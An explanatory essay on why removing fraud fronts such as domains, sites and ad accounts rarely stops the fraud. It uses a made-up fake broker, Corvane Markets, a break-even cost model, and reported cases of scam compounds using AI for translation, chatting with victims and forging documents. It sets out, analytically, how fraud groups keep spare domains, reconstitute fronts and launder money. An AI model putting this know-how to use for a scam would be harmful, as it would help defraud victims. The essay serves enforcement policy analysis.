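# Why taking down AI-enabled fraud fronts often fails to stop the fraud, and what might work better

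## How fraud operations put up fronts and how fronts are removed

Online fraud reaches people through fronts, the replaceable public faces that make a fraud look like an ordinary business. A front can be a website, a registered company, an advertising account or a phone number. The usual response is a takedown, in which a web host, domain seller, platform, regulator, court or police force removes the front. Banks have relied on takedowns against fake login pages since at least the mid-2000s, and authorities have since used them against fake shops and fake brokers.

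Fronts come back after they are removed. For *Taking Down Websites to Prevent Crime* (2016), Hutchings, Clayton and Anderson interviewed 24 people who request or carry out removals, and nearly all of them used the term "whack-a-mole". New phishing sites (copies of a real organisation's pages that collect passwords and card numbers) appeared within minutes or hours of a removal. When a fraudster can replace a front that fast, what a removal achieves depends on its purpose and on how much of the fraud was carried out through the front.

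### From purchase to return

Corvane Markets is a made-up example of a fake investment platform, but each step described here is common in real fraud. The group behind it starts by buying domain names from a registrar, a company that sells names under endings such as .com or .shop. A separate organisation, the registry, runs each ending and keeps the master list of its names. The group buys forty similar names at once because it expects to lose some.

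Little prevents fraud operations from registering domains in bulk. Many registrars offer automated tools that let high-volume customers register names rapidly, according to ICANN's *Preliminary Issue Report on a PDP on DNS Abuse* (2025). ICANN's contracts bind registrars and the registries of generic endings such as .com. *DNS Abuse Mitigation* (2026), GAC's briefing for the governments that advise ICANN, records that these contracts do not limit bulk buying. *AI & DNS Abuse* (Schoo, 2026) illustrates the result with 2,227 domains from August 2025 that came through just two registrars, and with runs of names such as "uk-dwpukd" and "uk-dwpuke", which differ by one letter and evoke Britain's Department for Work and Pensions.

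The group next builds the site from a template it has used before, with price charts and a customer account page, and rents hosting for it. Generative AI can now produce the site's text and the faces shown for the management team. The group also registers a limited company so that it can show a genuine company number at the foot of the page. Then it opens an advertising account and runs adverts that lead to a short form that collects a name and phone number.

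A caller using a number that looks local phones the people who fill in the form and suggests a small first deposit. Within days the account page shows a profit, but the operators type in the figures themselves. Victims then make larger deposits, some by card and others by bank transfer. The card payments go through a merchant account, which an acquiring bank provides so that a seller can receive them. The transfers go to a money mule, a person who receives stolen money in their account and passes it on.

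After five weeks, one customer asks for her money back, is told she must first pay a tax, and reports the site. The financial regulator publishes a warning, and a police unit writes to the registrar. The registrar suspends the domain name, so browsers can no longer find the site, but its files remain on the server. That evening the group points the second of its forty domain names at the same server and changes the logo. The callers ring existing customers from new numbers and say that Corvane has merged with a larger platform and that all balances are safe.

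This return of the same operation behind a new front is called reconstitution. Displacement is the broader term for any movement of offenders or customers to another front, method, place or target after enforcement. If the group had switched from fake trading to fake parcel-delivery texts, that would also have been displacement.

### The front and the core operation

The core operation is the part of a fraud that survives the loss of a front. A front needs a name, hosting, a source of visitors and enough polish to pass a quick look, and it needs them for only a few weeks. The core takes longer to assemble. It needs callers who can keep a worried customer paying, lists of people who have paid before, the account-page software, suppliers who ask few questions, and a way to collect money. Payment collection belongs partly to the front, since a single merchant account or money mule may be nearly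 as disposable as a domain, but the ability to find the next one belongs to the core.

The clearest technical example of the split is the rock-phish gang, which Moore and Clayton (2007) tracked in *Examining the Impact of Website Take-down on Phishing*. The gang accounted for about half of the phishing reports in their data. An ordinary phishing site at the time usually sat on one hacked machine, so removing the pages there shut it down. The rock-phish gang kept its fake bank pages on back-end servers, up to 20 of them at a time, and used hacked machines only to relay visitors. It bought short, meaningless domain names and pointed them at whichever relays still worked.

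Over eight weeks, Moore and Clayton counted 421 of these domains and 125 relay addresses. Defenders constantly removed both, but the whole system failed only once, at the start. New relays appeared in step with removals (the daily counts had a correlation of 0.74), so the researchers suspected that the gang had automated replacement. With this design, a registrar saw a nonsense name and an internet provider saw a hacked machine, and neither could easily tell that it was part of a bank fraud. Removing a name or a relay did not affect the back-end servers, which could be almost anywhere.

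### Who can remove what

Nobody can remove the whole of Corvane Markets with one decision.

| Who | What triggers action | What stays untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Web host | A notice, or the host's own monitoring, shows a breach of its terms | The domain name, which the group can point at another host |
| Registrar | Evidence of phishing, malware or similar abuse, or a court order | The site's files, and names bought from other registrars |
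| Registry | The same kinds of evidence, which it may simply refer to the registrar | Names under other endings |
| Advertising platform | A complaint or automated check finds a breach of its advertising rules | The website, and everyone who has already left a phone number |
| Telephone company | Fraud reports about a number, or an official request | The callers, and their numbers with other companies |
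| Company register | Missing filings or, in some countries, false ones | The people, who can form another company |
| Regulator | Signs that a firm is selling investments without permission | The site itself, unless a host or registrar also acts |
| Court | An application that meets the legal test | Whatever the order does not name |
| Police | A report serious enough to justify an investigation | Often, suspects and servers abroad |

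The registrar's duty is the most closely defined of these, but it fits Corvane badly. Since 5 April 2024, ICANN's contracts have required a registrar with "actionable evidence" of DNS abuse to act promptly to stop or disrupt it. ICANN's *Compliance With DNS Abuse Obligations in the Registrar Accreditation Agreement* defines DNS abuse as malware, botnets, phishing, pharming (secretly redirecting people to fake sites) and spam that delivers any of the other four. There is no fixed deadline, but in ICANN's worked example a registrar suspends a fake bank login page within two business days.

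A fake broker that copies nobody and takes deposits by bank transfer does not clearly fit any of these categories. A 2026 article on CircleID, an internet-industry site, lists fraud and scams among the harms that can fall outside the definition. Domain Name Wire's *Does a sophisticated scam that includes using a domain name count as DNS abuse?* (2022) describes a borderline case in which the domain was only one part of the scam. Fraudsters registered a name close to that of a real company, Future Test, advertised jobs there and interviewed applicants online. A separate rule covers illegal activity in general. The DNS Research Federation notes that it requires registrars to review well-founded reports within 24 hours. But a review need not lead to a removal, and Hutchings and colleagues add that the rule covers reports from police and similar bodies only where the registrar has a physical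 office.

A registrar that confirms abuse on one of the Corvane group's domains has no contractual duty to check the other 39, so the group may lose only one name at a time. GNSO's *DNSAM PDP 1 Initial Report* (2026), from the ICANN body that makes policy for generic domains, proposes requiring registrars to check for associated names, using signs such as a shared account, shared infrastructure or a naming pattern. The check would cover only the registrar's own customers. If the group had split its purchases between two registrars, the second would have no duty to look until it had evidence against a name registered through it. The proposal is not yet binding. CADE's *ICANN opens public comment on DNS abuse mitigation proposals* reports that it went out for public comment in August 2026.

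Most takedowns start with a request that the recipient is free to refuse. Private firms do better than police at getting these requests granted because they know which providers want a web form and which want a phone call in Mandarin. One police officer told Hutchings and colleagues that registrars asked for a court order in about 80% of cases, and another said formal help from abroad could take three months.

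Britain has legislated to give such requests more force. Under the Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, a judge can order a registry or registrar, at home or overseas, to suspend a name for up to 12 months, with the possibility of extension. Nominet's *UK Crime and Policing Act*, by the company that runs .uk, lists four conditions:

- someone is using the name for serious crime, or will use it;
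- there is a link to the UK, such as a victim there;
- suspension is necessary and proportionate;
- nothing short of an order would work, or acting without one would seriously harm the effort against the crime.

Police, the National Crime Agency, the tax authority, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Gambling Commission can apply. The powers need secondary legislation, which the Home Office expected to have in place by the end of November 2026.

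Because the wording includes "will use it", an order could in principle cover names that are not yet doing harm, which registrars have often refused to suspend. That could include Corvane's unused stock, if the police knew which names were in it. A registrar abroad may not obey a British judge, however. For .uk names, the voluntary route remains the first choice. Nominet runs some checks on an agency's request and then, Domain Incite reports, gives the owner 48 hours' notice unless the risk is imminent. That is longer than the one evening Corvane needed. The same legislation also targets the supply of phone identities, with new offences of possessing and supplying "SIM farms", which run many SIM cards at once, according to the UK government's *Delegated Powers Memorandum* (2025).

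How quickly a site comes down may still depend less on legal powers than on who requests the removal. *The Impact of Incentives on Notice and Take-down* (Moore and Clayton, 2008) compared removal times for different kinds of content and concluded that the requester's incentives mattered more than anything else, including the available penalties and the tricks used to obstruct removal. A bank wants sites that impersonate it removed and typically ignores the rest. In Moore and Clayton's 2007 data, phishing domains on the rock-phish gang's newest network lasted 196 hours on average, while 15 domains on the same kind of network, mostly sites recruiting money mules, lasted 463 hours. Those sites harmed all banks without impersonating any of them. Corvane also uses no real company's brand, so no company has a strong reason to pursue it, and the work falls to regulators, police and volunteer groups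 such as Artists Against 419, which targets wholly fictitious firms.

### What a takedown can be for

The aims of removing fronts include shortening victims' exposure, raising the fraudster's costs, gathering evidence, deterring offenders and ending the operation. Banks also remove sites to protect their own reputations. A takedown can succeed in shortening victims' exposure yet do nothing to end the operation.

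Of the aims of a takedown, reducing people's exposure to the fraud has the strongest support. Using visitor logs and stolen data left on phishing sites, Moore and Clayton estimated that a site had about 18 victims if it was removed within a day of the first report, and about 8 more for each further day. By that estimate, removing a site on day one instead of day five would spare about 32 people. The daily pattern comes from only 20 sites, so the numbers are rough, but removal helps even if the gang has a new site up by morning, because people who open the previous day's email find a dead link. This applies only partly to Corvane. Suspending its domain name protects people who have just seen the advert, but customers already on the phone with a caller will follow that caller to the next site.

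Each removal raises costs a little, because somebody has to buy a new domain name and set up a server. This matters only if the added cost is large compared with what the front earns. The added cost varies with the type of fraud. An illicit marketplace relies on its reputation, which it must rebuild under a new name. Phishing sites have no reputation to rebuild, and one person interviewed by Hutchings and colleagues called them "disposable" and said that replacement was usually automated.

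Collecting evidence can conflict with both of these aims. Investigators who seize a server intact may find victim lists and payment records, whereas quickly suspending the domain yields neither and warns the operators. Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, which deals with child abuse imagery, at one stage waited some days before asking for removals so that police could collect evidence, which left the material online longer.

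To be deterred, an offender has to expect something worse than losing a domain. One officer in the same interviews recalled that similar sites went offline voluntarily after a high-profile arrest, which is better evidence for the deterrent effect of arrests than of takedowns. Two interviewees who handle removal requests thought that prompt removal discouraged offenders from returning to the same hosting company. They may well be right, but a takedown firm saw such offenders move to providers that respond slowly.

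Ending an operation requires reaching its core, and sometimes even that is not enough. After police arrested the operator of Silk Road, an online drug market, in 2013, Silk Road 2.0 opened under another person using the same alias, "Dread Pirate Roberts".

A count of takedowns measures none of the five. Some organisations count requests sent, some count a returning site as a new success, and some count every separate address that leads to the same page. The rock-phish gang sent out unique addresses in its emails, so 18,680 public reports described only 421 domains.

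### Boiler rooms, phoenix companies and domain churn

The Corvane group is a boiler room, a sales operation that uses high-pressure calls or messages to sell worthless or non-existent investments. It changes its name when warnings start to turn up in searches, but keeps its callers and customer lists.

A phoenix company is a new company that carries on the business of a failed one, often leaving its debts behind. The business may be real, such as a building firm with the same director, vans and customers as before. Losses are more likely to fall on suppliers, staff and the tax authority than on strangers who answered an advert, and the cycle of failure and restart tends to take months or years. Starting again after an honest failure is generally legal, so an investigator has to show more than the restart.

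Domain churn is the technique of continually registering, using and abandoning domain names. A boiler room or a phishing gang may use it, and one cycle can take only hours. AEI's *The Internet's Continuous Crime Problem* reports an Interisle Consulting Group estimate that criminals bought about 20% of all new generic domains in 2025, some 16.8 million names. By May 2026, at least 8.5 million of those were on blocklists, which browsers, networks and email services use to block harmful addresses.

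In all three cases, the people carry on after the name is gone, but the name goes for different reasons. A phoenix company's owners usually want to get rid of the old company because it holds the debts. A boiler room would often keep its name if the warnings stopped. Churn can be a reaction to takedowns, but it isn't always. The rock-phish gang kept buying domains while its old ones still worked, and Moore and Clayton thought this was probably because spam filters had begun to recognise the old ones.

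## When removal can make a fraud unprofitable

A fraud group that loses a front will replace it as long as it expects the next one to earn more than it costs. A small model shows roughly how fast defenders would have to remove fronts to change that expectation. Its dollar figures are only illustrative.

Suppose a front earns r dollars an hour while it is live, lasts L hours and costs c dollars to replace. If the group has spares ready, as Corvane did with its forty domain names, the next front opens as soon as the last one closes. Each front brings in rL dollars and costs c, so the group's profit per hour is:

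r − c/L

This is negative only when L is below c/r, the time a front takes to earn back its cost. At r = $50 an hour, defenders have to remove a $500 front within 10 hours to cause a loss, and a $20 front within 24 minutes. If defenders removed every front after five hours, a group using $500 fronts would lose $50 an hour, while a group using $20 fronts would still make $46 an hour.

Replacement costs can be very small compared with earnings. *Business Model of a Botnet* (2018) examined four ways of making money from a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. In three of them, set-up costs were at most 1.1% of one month's revenue, or about eight hours' revenue for a business that earns around the clock. That covers setting up the whole business, so replacing one front would presumably cost less.

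### Wages and downtime

Few groups can restart instantly, and most have people to pay. Let d be the hours it takes to rebuild and F the running costs per hour, which the group pays whether or not a front is live. One full cycle now lasts L + d hours, and the operation survives if:

(rL − c)/(L + d) > F

Suppose each front costs c = $20 and earns r = $50 an hour for L = 10 hours, and the operation then goes d = 14 hours without a front. Each front earns $500, which leaves $480 after its cost for a 24-hour cycle, or $20 an hour. The operation loses money if its callers cost $30 an hour but stays profitable if they cost $5, even though defenders remove its fronts just as quickly in both cases.

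Rearranging the condition gives the break-even lifetime, (c + Fd)/(r − F). With the same 14-hour delay, defenders would have to remove each front within these times to cause a loss:

| Cost of a front | Running costs of $30 an hour | Running costs of $5 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 46 hours | 12 hours 40 minutes |
| $20 | 22 hours | 2 hours |

Fraudsters therefore benefit from cheaper labour as well as cheaper websites. Starting from the 46-hour case, the cut in running costs helps them more than the cut in the price of a front.

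A fall from $30 to $5 is plausible. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) investigated romance-baiting scams, in which a scammer builds an online relationship with a victim and then steers them into a fake investment. About 87% of the workforce handled the early text conversations, which are repetitive and scripted enough for language models to take over. If wages are proportional to headcount, automating all of that work would cut a $30 bill to about $4, excluding the cost of the model.

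*I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026), which tests whether AI models will run a marketplace scam, points out that an AI-run version still costs money because every conversation uses tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for). But according to *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025), the cost of running a model at a given level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold in three years.

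When these costs arise may matter as much as their size. A group usually has to pay or house its callers while the site is down, but an idle language model costs almost nothing. If the group pays the $5 an hour only while the front is live, the rebuilding delay no longer affects whether the front breaks even. The front then clears $45 an hour and earns back its $20 in 27 minutes, however long the next one takes to build. The group still loses income while it rebuilds, but it no longer spends its savings on payroll.

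### The case for chokepoints

Suppose that the group also loses one scarce input with each removal, such as a payment account that takes $1,000 to replace. If the group has spares ready and pays no wages, the front and the account together cost $1,020, so the group loses money if the front is removed within about 20 hours. Some hosts and registrars can remove a front within 20 hours, but very few could reliably do so within 24 minutes. This is the argument for targeting chokepoints, which are resources that a fraud needs, that few suppliers offer, and that are slow or expensive to replace.

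The argument depends on the group losing its scarce input, the merchant account, each time a front is taken down. If it loses only one account for every ten websites taken down, the account adds $100 to the cost of each website, and the break-even time drops to under two and a half hours. The $1,000 cost of replacing a merchant account is a placeholder, and the real figure would have to be measured.

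Two fraud specialists at Grab, a ride-hailing and delivery company in Southeast Asia, make a more formal version of this argument. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (He and Loh, 2026) argues that an organised group cannot combine scale, low costs and many separate ways of cashing out. Fake accounts, scripts and devices get cheaper per unit as a group grows, but cash-out accounts don't, because each one needs its own identity check or its own recruited money mule. A group that wants to grow large and keep its costs low therefore has to send its takings through a small number of recipients.

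He and Loh tested this on records of two fraud incidents. In one, which involved abuse of promotional offers, a crude warning sign was right only 16% of the time across the platform. When they looked for recipients whose payments carried the sign unusually often, more than 91% of the users they flagged were fraudsters. That would be hard to achieve if the money had gone out through thousands of unconnected accounts, so it is good evidence that cash-out was concentrated in that incident. It doesn't show how much replacing the accounts would cost. He and Loh accept that the constraint weakens where cryptocurrency exchanges have lax controls or where software can resell digital goods automatically.

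### Missed sites and uneven takings

The model treats L as one number, but defenders can only remove fronts they know about. CircleID's *$300 Million Annual Loss Due to Non-Cooperation in Fight Against Phishing* (2008) reported research showing that phishing sites lasted about five days longer when the company hired to remove them didn't know about them, and about two days longer when it found out later than somebody else.

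Moore and Clayton found a similar gap in their 2008 study of incentives, which covered attacks in January on two well-known brands owned by one e-commerce company. The 240 fake pages on free web hosting that the company knew about stayed up for an average of 4.3 hours, compared with 114.7 hours for another 155 that it missed.

With these lifetimes and a cost of $500 per front, fraudsters in the model lose $285 on each page the company knew about and make $5,235 on each page it missed. Across all 395 pages, the average lifetime is 47.6 hours and the average profit is $1,880. Removing every known page instantly would have cut the average lifetime only to 45 hours. The company missed about two in five pages, and to reach the 10-hour break-even point without faster removals, it could have missed no more than about one in 20.

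This calculation probably overstates what the missed pages earned, because it assumes that they earned at the same rate throughout. A phishing site needs fresh spam to bring in victims, and Moore and Clayton note that an old site does little harm once nobody is advertising it.

The evidence on how takings change over a site's life is thin, and again comes from only 20 sites. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Current State of Phishing Attack and Defence*, an earlier version of their study of the rock-phish gang, Moore and Clayton (2007) estimate that on the day a site was first reported, an average of 22 visitors reached the page confirming that they had submitted their details. The next day, 24 did. Responses then continued at a fairly high level until removal. About half the submissions in a separate sample were obviously fake. Responses also varied widely between sites, and one site that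 Moore and Clayton left out drew more than 500 in a day. A group running many fronts can lose money on most of them and still profit overall if one occasionally draws that many responses.

Daily figures don't show what happens in the first few hours, which matter most for cheap fronts. Suppose a front takes in $300 in its first hour and $25 an hour after that. A $500 front would still need nine hours to pay for itself, close to the 10 hours in the simple model, but a $20 front would need only four minutes instead of 24.

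Corvane's takings follow the opposite pattern, because the large deposits arrive weeks after the first contact, possibly through the next website. The value of a Corvane front depends on how many new customers the callers reach through it before it goes down.

### Who wants the site gone

The average lifetimes in Moore and Clayton's 2008 study show how heavily the speed of removal depends on who is asking:

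| Content | Who was trying to remove it | Average lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing pages on free hosting, known to the brand owner | The impersonated company | 4 hours |
| Fake escrow agents | Volunteers | 222 hours |
| Money mule recruitment sites | Mainly volunteers, as a low priority | 308 hours |
| Child sexual abuse images | Hotlines and police, country by country | 719 hours |
| Illegal online pharmacies | Apparently almost nobody | 1,371 hours |

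(A fake escrow agent pretends to hold a buyer's money safely until the goods arrive.)

The law explains little of this pattern. Courts were rarely involved in removing phishing sites, and no statute set out what a removal notice had to contain. Child sexual abuse images were illegal almost everywhere, yet they stayed online far longer than phishing sites. Moore and Clayton attribute this to how the work was divided. Banks and volunteers wrote directly to hosting companies anywhere in the world, whereas the Internet Watch Foundation passed foreign cases to police or a hotline in the country concerned and took no further action.

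Technical tricks affected how long sites stayed up, but less than motivation did. The pharmacies used fast-flux hosting, which keeps switching a domain between hijacked machines. Phishing domains that also used it lasted 96 hours on average, while the pharmacies lasted about 14 times as long.

These comparisons mix different sources and different kinds of offender, so they can't isolate the effect of incentives. One pair of cases comes closer to doing so. In October 2007, a gang recruiting money mules impersonated a real firm, Draper Investment, under seven domain names. All seven sites disappeared at about noon on the same day, after an average of 40 hours, and the firm seems to have pushed for their removal. About a week later, the gang reused the website design for an invented firm, Cronos Investment, and those sites lasted 214 hours on average. This is only one pair, but the gang and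 design were the same, and the main difference was whether a real company had a reason to complain.

Corvane is much more like Cronos or a fake escrow agent than like a fake bank. If its fronts lasted 222 hours and earned $50 an hour, each would have to cost more than $11,000 to replace for removal to cause a loss. For this kind of fraud, finding someone with a strong reason to pursue the sites may help more than speeding up a removal process that nobody starts.

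### How offenders respond

The model also assumes that fraudsters carry on as before, when in practice they adjust. *Modeling Malicious Domain Name Take-down Dynamics* (Spring, 2014) allows for some of this with a more elaborate model, adapted from equations for combat and for predators and prey. In these equations, the number of live malicious domains rises as attackers maintain old names and activate new ones, and falls as defenders spend more on removal. The attackers' resources grow with what they steal and shrink with the costs of registering and maintaining names, of engineering, and of criminal penalties.

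Spring then argues that almost all of those costs are close to zero. Attackers can use free names, hacked machines or stolen credit cards, and they can reuse code. He treats the penalties for international cybercrime as essentially zero. With essentially no costs to subtract, the attackers' resources can only grow. Faster blocking doesn't solve this, because defenders can react to a malicious name only after someone uses it, and a single use of a free name can be enough to make a profit.

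This is the same result as letting c fall to zero in the simpler model, so it depends on costs really being near zero. Spring did not fit his equations to data or simulate them. He also ties the attackers' income to all losses to date, where current losses would make more sense, and this choice accounts for part of the ever-faster growth in their profits. The point about a single use holds despite these problems, and it supports his main recommendations, which are to block names before anyone uses them, limit bulk registration and put pressure on registrars, banks and the offenders themselves.

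Attackers can adapt to blocking in advance. When defenders tried it against Conficker, malware that took instructions from a changing list of domains, a new version generated 50,000 random domain names a day. Each infected machine tried about 500 of them, and the defenders could not keep up.

Offenders find some parts of a front harder to replace than others. The rock-phish gang's purchases of new domains followed removals only weakly (a correlation of 0.37), while its replacement of relay machines followed removals more closely. Moore and Clayton suggested that the gang still chose domains by hand because buying them was harder and more expensive to automate. If so, suspending a domain was probably a bigger setback for the gang than cleaning up a relay.

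A surge in new fronts can also slow removal down. If a team can remove 100 sites a day and fraudsters put up 80, the team keeps pace and each site is removed quickly. If they put up 150, the backlog grows by 50 a day, sites last longer, and fraud becomes more profitable, which attracts more of it. *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (Kleiman, 2009) describes this kind of feedback in law enforcement generally, drawing on a mathematical model Kleiman developed with Beau Kilmer. The same people under the same authority can settle into either good or bad behaviour, and a temporary increase in enforcement can have a lasting effect. A short burst of removals that cleared the backlog might therefore achieve more than the same effort spread over a year. However, their work is about punishing people, and losing a $20 domain is a very mild punishment.

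Fraudsters may also move to something else entirely, but research on ordinary crime is encouraging. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder to commit. Evaluators found displacement in 26% of the 572 cases where they looked for it. In 27%, crime that the measure had not targeted fell instead. In the 13 studies that allowed a full comparison, less crime generally moved elsewhere than was prevented.

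That 26% is not a reliable estimate for fraud fronts. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* says offenders are more likely to move if they want money, are committed to crime as a career, already know how to commit the next offence and have an opportunity close at hand. A professional fraud group with a stock of domains meets all four conditions. The center also warns that researchers can miss displacement when offenders switch to crimes that are hard to detect, such as internet fraud.

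The measures in the review also differ from a takedown because they mostly close off an opportunity for crime, whereas removing one fake broker leaves offenders able to set up another. For example, new identification procedures in Sweden greatly reduced cheque fraud, with no sign that offenders had moved to other crimes.

### Arrest and the supply of offenders

The break-even model leaves out the risk of arrest. Economists have modelled this risk since the 1960s, starting from the assumption in *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974) that people offend when they expect to gain more from doing so than from other uses of their time. *Crime, Punishment, and the Market for Offenses* (Ehrlich, 1996) defines the expected return from an offence as the payoff, minus the direct costs, minus the wages the offender could have earned legally, minus the probability of conviction multiplied by the penalty.

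The last term can outweigh everything that takedowns add. The operation with $5 running costs makes a profit of $15 an hour, or about $10,800 in a 30-day month. Suppose a conviction would be as bad for its operator as losing $500,000. A monthly chance of conviction of just over 2% would then cancel the profit, even if nobody removed fronts any faster. But if the group is in a country that won't investigate it, the chance of conviction is close to zero and a longer sentence makes hardly any difference. Ehrlich thought the evidence strongly, though not conclusively, supported a deterrent effect from both the probability and the severity of punishment, and he noted that estimates of its size varied.

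Repeat offending fits this framework. People who take up fraud have already accepted some risk of getting caught, so losing a front, or even serving a sentence, may not change whether they expect fraud to be profitable. They are likely to stop only if something changes the expected return, such as a higher risk of arrest or a better lawful job.

Removing the offenders themselves may not reduce total fraud either. Ehrlich shows that when many others are willing to offend at the current rate of return, new entrants replace the people in prison or existing offenders commit more crimes. He expected this to happen more with sellers of illegal goods than with violent criminals. Fraud is probably closer to selling illegal goods in this respect, at least for jobs that need little skill. An experienced manager with good payment contacts may be much harder to replace.

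By the same reasoning, takedowns could prevent more fraud than the break-even model implies. Becker observed that in a competitive fraud industry, victims' losses would roughly equal the offenders' costs, including their time and compensation for risk. The least profitable groups in such an industry would make barely enough to continue, so a modest rise in the cost of fronts could push some of them out while Corvane stayed profitable. Cheaper fronts would draw groups back in until competition for victims used up the extra profit. How much fraud takedowns prevent in this way depends on how many groups are near break-even, which can't be determined from theory alone.

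## What generative AI has made cheaper for fraud operations

In the break-even model, AI could help a fraud group by cutting the cost of each new front, cutting the wages the group pays, or raising what a front earns per hour. The clearest savings so far are in writing, translating and chatting, which used to need someone fluent in the victim's language. A fraud group has to get domains, advertising accounts and merchant accounts from somebody else, and there is little sign that AI has made those cheaper.

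| Input | Effect of AI on its cost | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Site design | Probably lower, but templates were already cheap | Fraud pages on AI website builders |
| Text and translation | Much lower | Repeated use by scam networks; phishing experiments |
| Images and video | Lower for made-to-order pictures; little evidence on video | Images from banned accounts; recognition tests |
| Voices | Probably lower | A police warning; a listening test |
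| Conversation with victims | Lower per conversation | Workers' accounts and leaked records; one small experiment |
| Forged documents | Probably lower | Images from one scam network |
| Domains | No clear effect | Registrars set the price |
| Advertising accounts | Little effect on the account, some on the adverts | Criminal forum posts; one banned network |
| Merchant accounts and laundering | No clear effect | Operators' efforts to make accounts last |

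The table gives directions rather than percentages because investigators usually learn what scammers used and rarely what they paid.

### Why fraud costs fall more slowly than AI prices

AI itself is getting cheaper quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, tracked the lowest cost of reaching set scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. It found that the cost of a given score fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a model could score 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, another model matched that score for $0.0004 a question. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower fall of 5- to 10-fold a year.

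A fraud group's costs need not fall nearly that fast, mainly because AI is only one of its expenses. Suppose a group spends $500 on a front, with $400 going to a designer and a writer and $100 to domains, phone numbers and an advertising account. If AI does the design and writing for $4, the front costs $104. At earnings of $50 an hour, the break-even time drops from 10 hours to about two. If the price of AI then falls another 13-fold, the group saves only $3.69 more, and the break-even time drops by less than five minutes.

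The 13-fold figure is also an average. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given level of performance falls about 75-fold a year when that level is new, but two years later it falls only 4.7-fold a year. AI models have long been able to translate and make small talk, so the slower rate is probably closer to the one scammers experience.

Roodman and Bye also warn that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what people pay. A scammer pays for failed attempts, for staff who check the output, and for new accounts when an AI company bans the old ones. Many scam groups also get their AI inside packaged software, and the sellers may keep part of any saving.

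### What investigators have seen scammers do

Most of the public record comes from AI companies describing accounts they have banned, and from people who obtained records from scam compounds. The compounds are guarded sites, many of them in Myanmar and Cambodia, where criminal groups house the workers who message victims. Some of the workers were trafficked. OpenAI can report only on groups that used its products and got caught, so all its cases involve AI and can't show how much fraud runs without it.

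Scammers have repeatedly used generative AI for translation. OpenAI (2025) described a romance and investment scam whose operators, apparently Chinese speakers in Cambodia, used ChatGPT to translate and write short comments in languages including Japanese. Another OpenAI (2025) case study covers a network with job-scam messages in six languages, including Swahili, Kinyarwanda and Haitian Creole. Most of that network's activity was translation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) notes that scammers also used ChatGPT to write messages that might be more engaging and "less obviously non-native".

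Generative AI also makes it cheaper to fake a crowd. In one investment scam that OpenAI investigated, anyone who joined a WhatsApp group saw half a dozen people discussing their trades, including an "investment expert". The scammers had written everyone's messages and translated the whole conversation from Chinese in a single block. Corvane could fill a customer forum in the same way without hiring anyone.

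Scam compounds can buy these abilities ready-made. *Deceptive by Design* (Di Girolamo, 2026), a study for the nonprofit C4ADS, examined the websites and source code of two sets of software that workers in Myanmar and the Philippines had used. One product offered translation in more than 100 languages across 14 social media and messaging platforms. It also had a role-play chatbot, built on GPT-4, that users could load with knowledge of a particular industry. Di Girolamo thinks this may let workers with little education pose as specialists. That is plausible, but the source code can't show how well the chatbot works on victims. *Research reveals how criminal gangs are using AI to improve financial scams* (Witts, 2026) reports that a TD Bank investigator demonstrated similar tools that August, including reply generators and databases for tracking victims.

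The best evidence on the use of AI to chat with targets comes from Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, whom traffickers took to a compound in Myanmar. He told the Associated Press that on a typical shift he chatted with more than 100 people across dozens of profiles, using software built on American AI models (*Four days to make victims fall in love*, 2026). Records he smuggled out show that he targeted about 50,000 people in at least 17 countries in one month. The wider investigation drew on tens of thousands of leaked files and interviews with 58 victims and three dozen current and former scammers (Kinetz, *Methodology for AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused*, 2026).

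Even so, 50,000 is the number of people he targeted, and far fewer will have paid. There is also no matching figure for a worker without the software. Reuters' *ChatGPT Was Used 'to Help Scammers Do Their Thing'* (2025) has the closest thing to a before-and-after account. In it, a Burmese man forced into romance scams in 2022 said that the release of ChatGPT that year transformed the job and let him woo dozens of people at once. If a worker went from 20 simultaneous conversations to 100, wages per conversation would fall by 80%, but neither man's account includes the number of conversations a worker could handle before.

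Few of these operations seem to have replaced people entirely. Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks* describes a fake dating agency, run from Cambodia and aimed at young men in Indonesia, that used both automated chatbots and staff who prompted the AI by hand. AI also helps to manage such staff. One tool that Di Girolamo examined took screenshots of workers' desktops and used more than 20 AI models to report on their behaviour. AI may therefore reduce spending on supervisors' wages as well as callers' wages.

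The clearest sign that criminals misuse AI for site design comes from Lovable, a service that builds websites from written descriptions. Recorded Future's *Market Opportunities and Advanced Strategies Increase the Impact and Resilience* (2025), a study of fake online shops, cites the security firm Proofpoint's finding that it had detected tens of thousands of malicious Lovable addresses since February 2025. This shows that criminals find the service useful, but not that it saved them much. There may also be far fewer separate frauds than addresses, as there were with the rock-phish gang.

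OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodia-based network that used ChatGPT to make a fake cryptocurrency trading screen and images of forged passports, legal notices and share-purchase confirmations. OpenAI estimated from the scammers' messages that the network may have interacted with hundreds of targets, but it could not verify mentions of people losing thousands of dollars. A victim may accept a picture of a passport that would fail a bank's identity check, so this is evidence that AI makes victims cheaper to persuade rather than that it makes bank accounts easier to access.

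Before AI, anyone could already get pictures of people for free by copying them from social media. Some sellers of AI scam tools apparently still do this. Di Girolamo found that the translation product's websites carried testimonials from probably fake customers, with headshots that seemed to come from other platforms. An AI-generated face has the advantage that a reverse image search won't trace it to a real person.

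Public evidence on AI-generated voices is more limited. The FBI warned in May 2025 that people impersonating senior US officials had been sending AI-generated voice messages since April. A recorded message takes less skill than the live sales calls that Corvane depends on, so the warning is weak evidence about the cost of those calls.

AI does little to lower the price of domain names. It can suggest names, but so can a short script, and the runs of near-identical names in Schoo's data appear to be script-generated. Recorded Future found discounted domains for sale on criminal forums, and fake-shop operators who had bought spare domains before any takedown request arrived.

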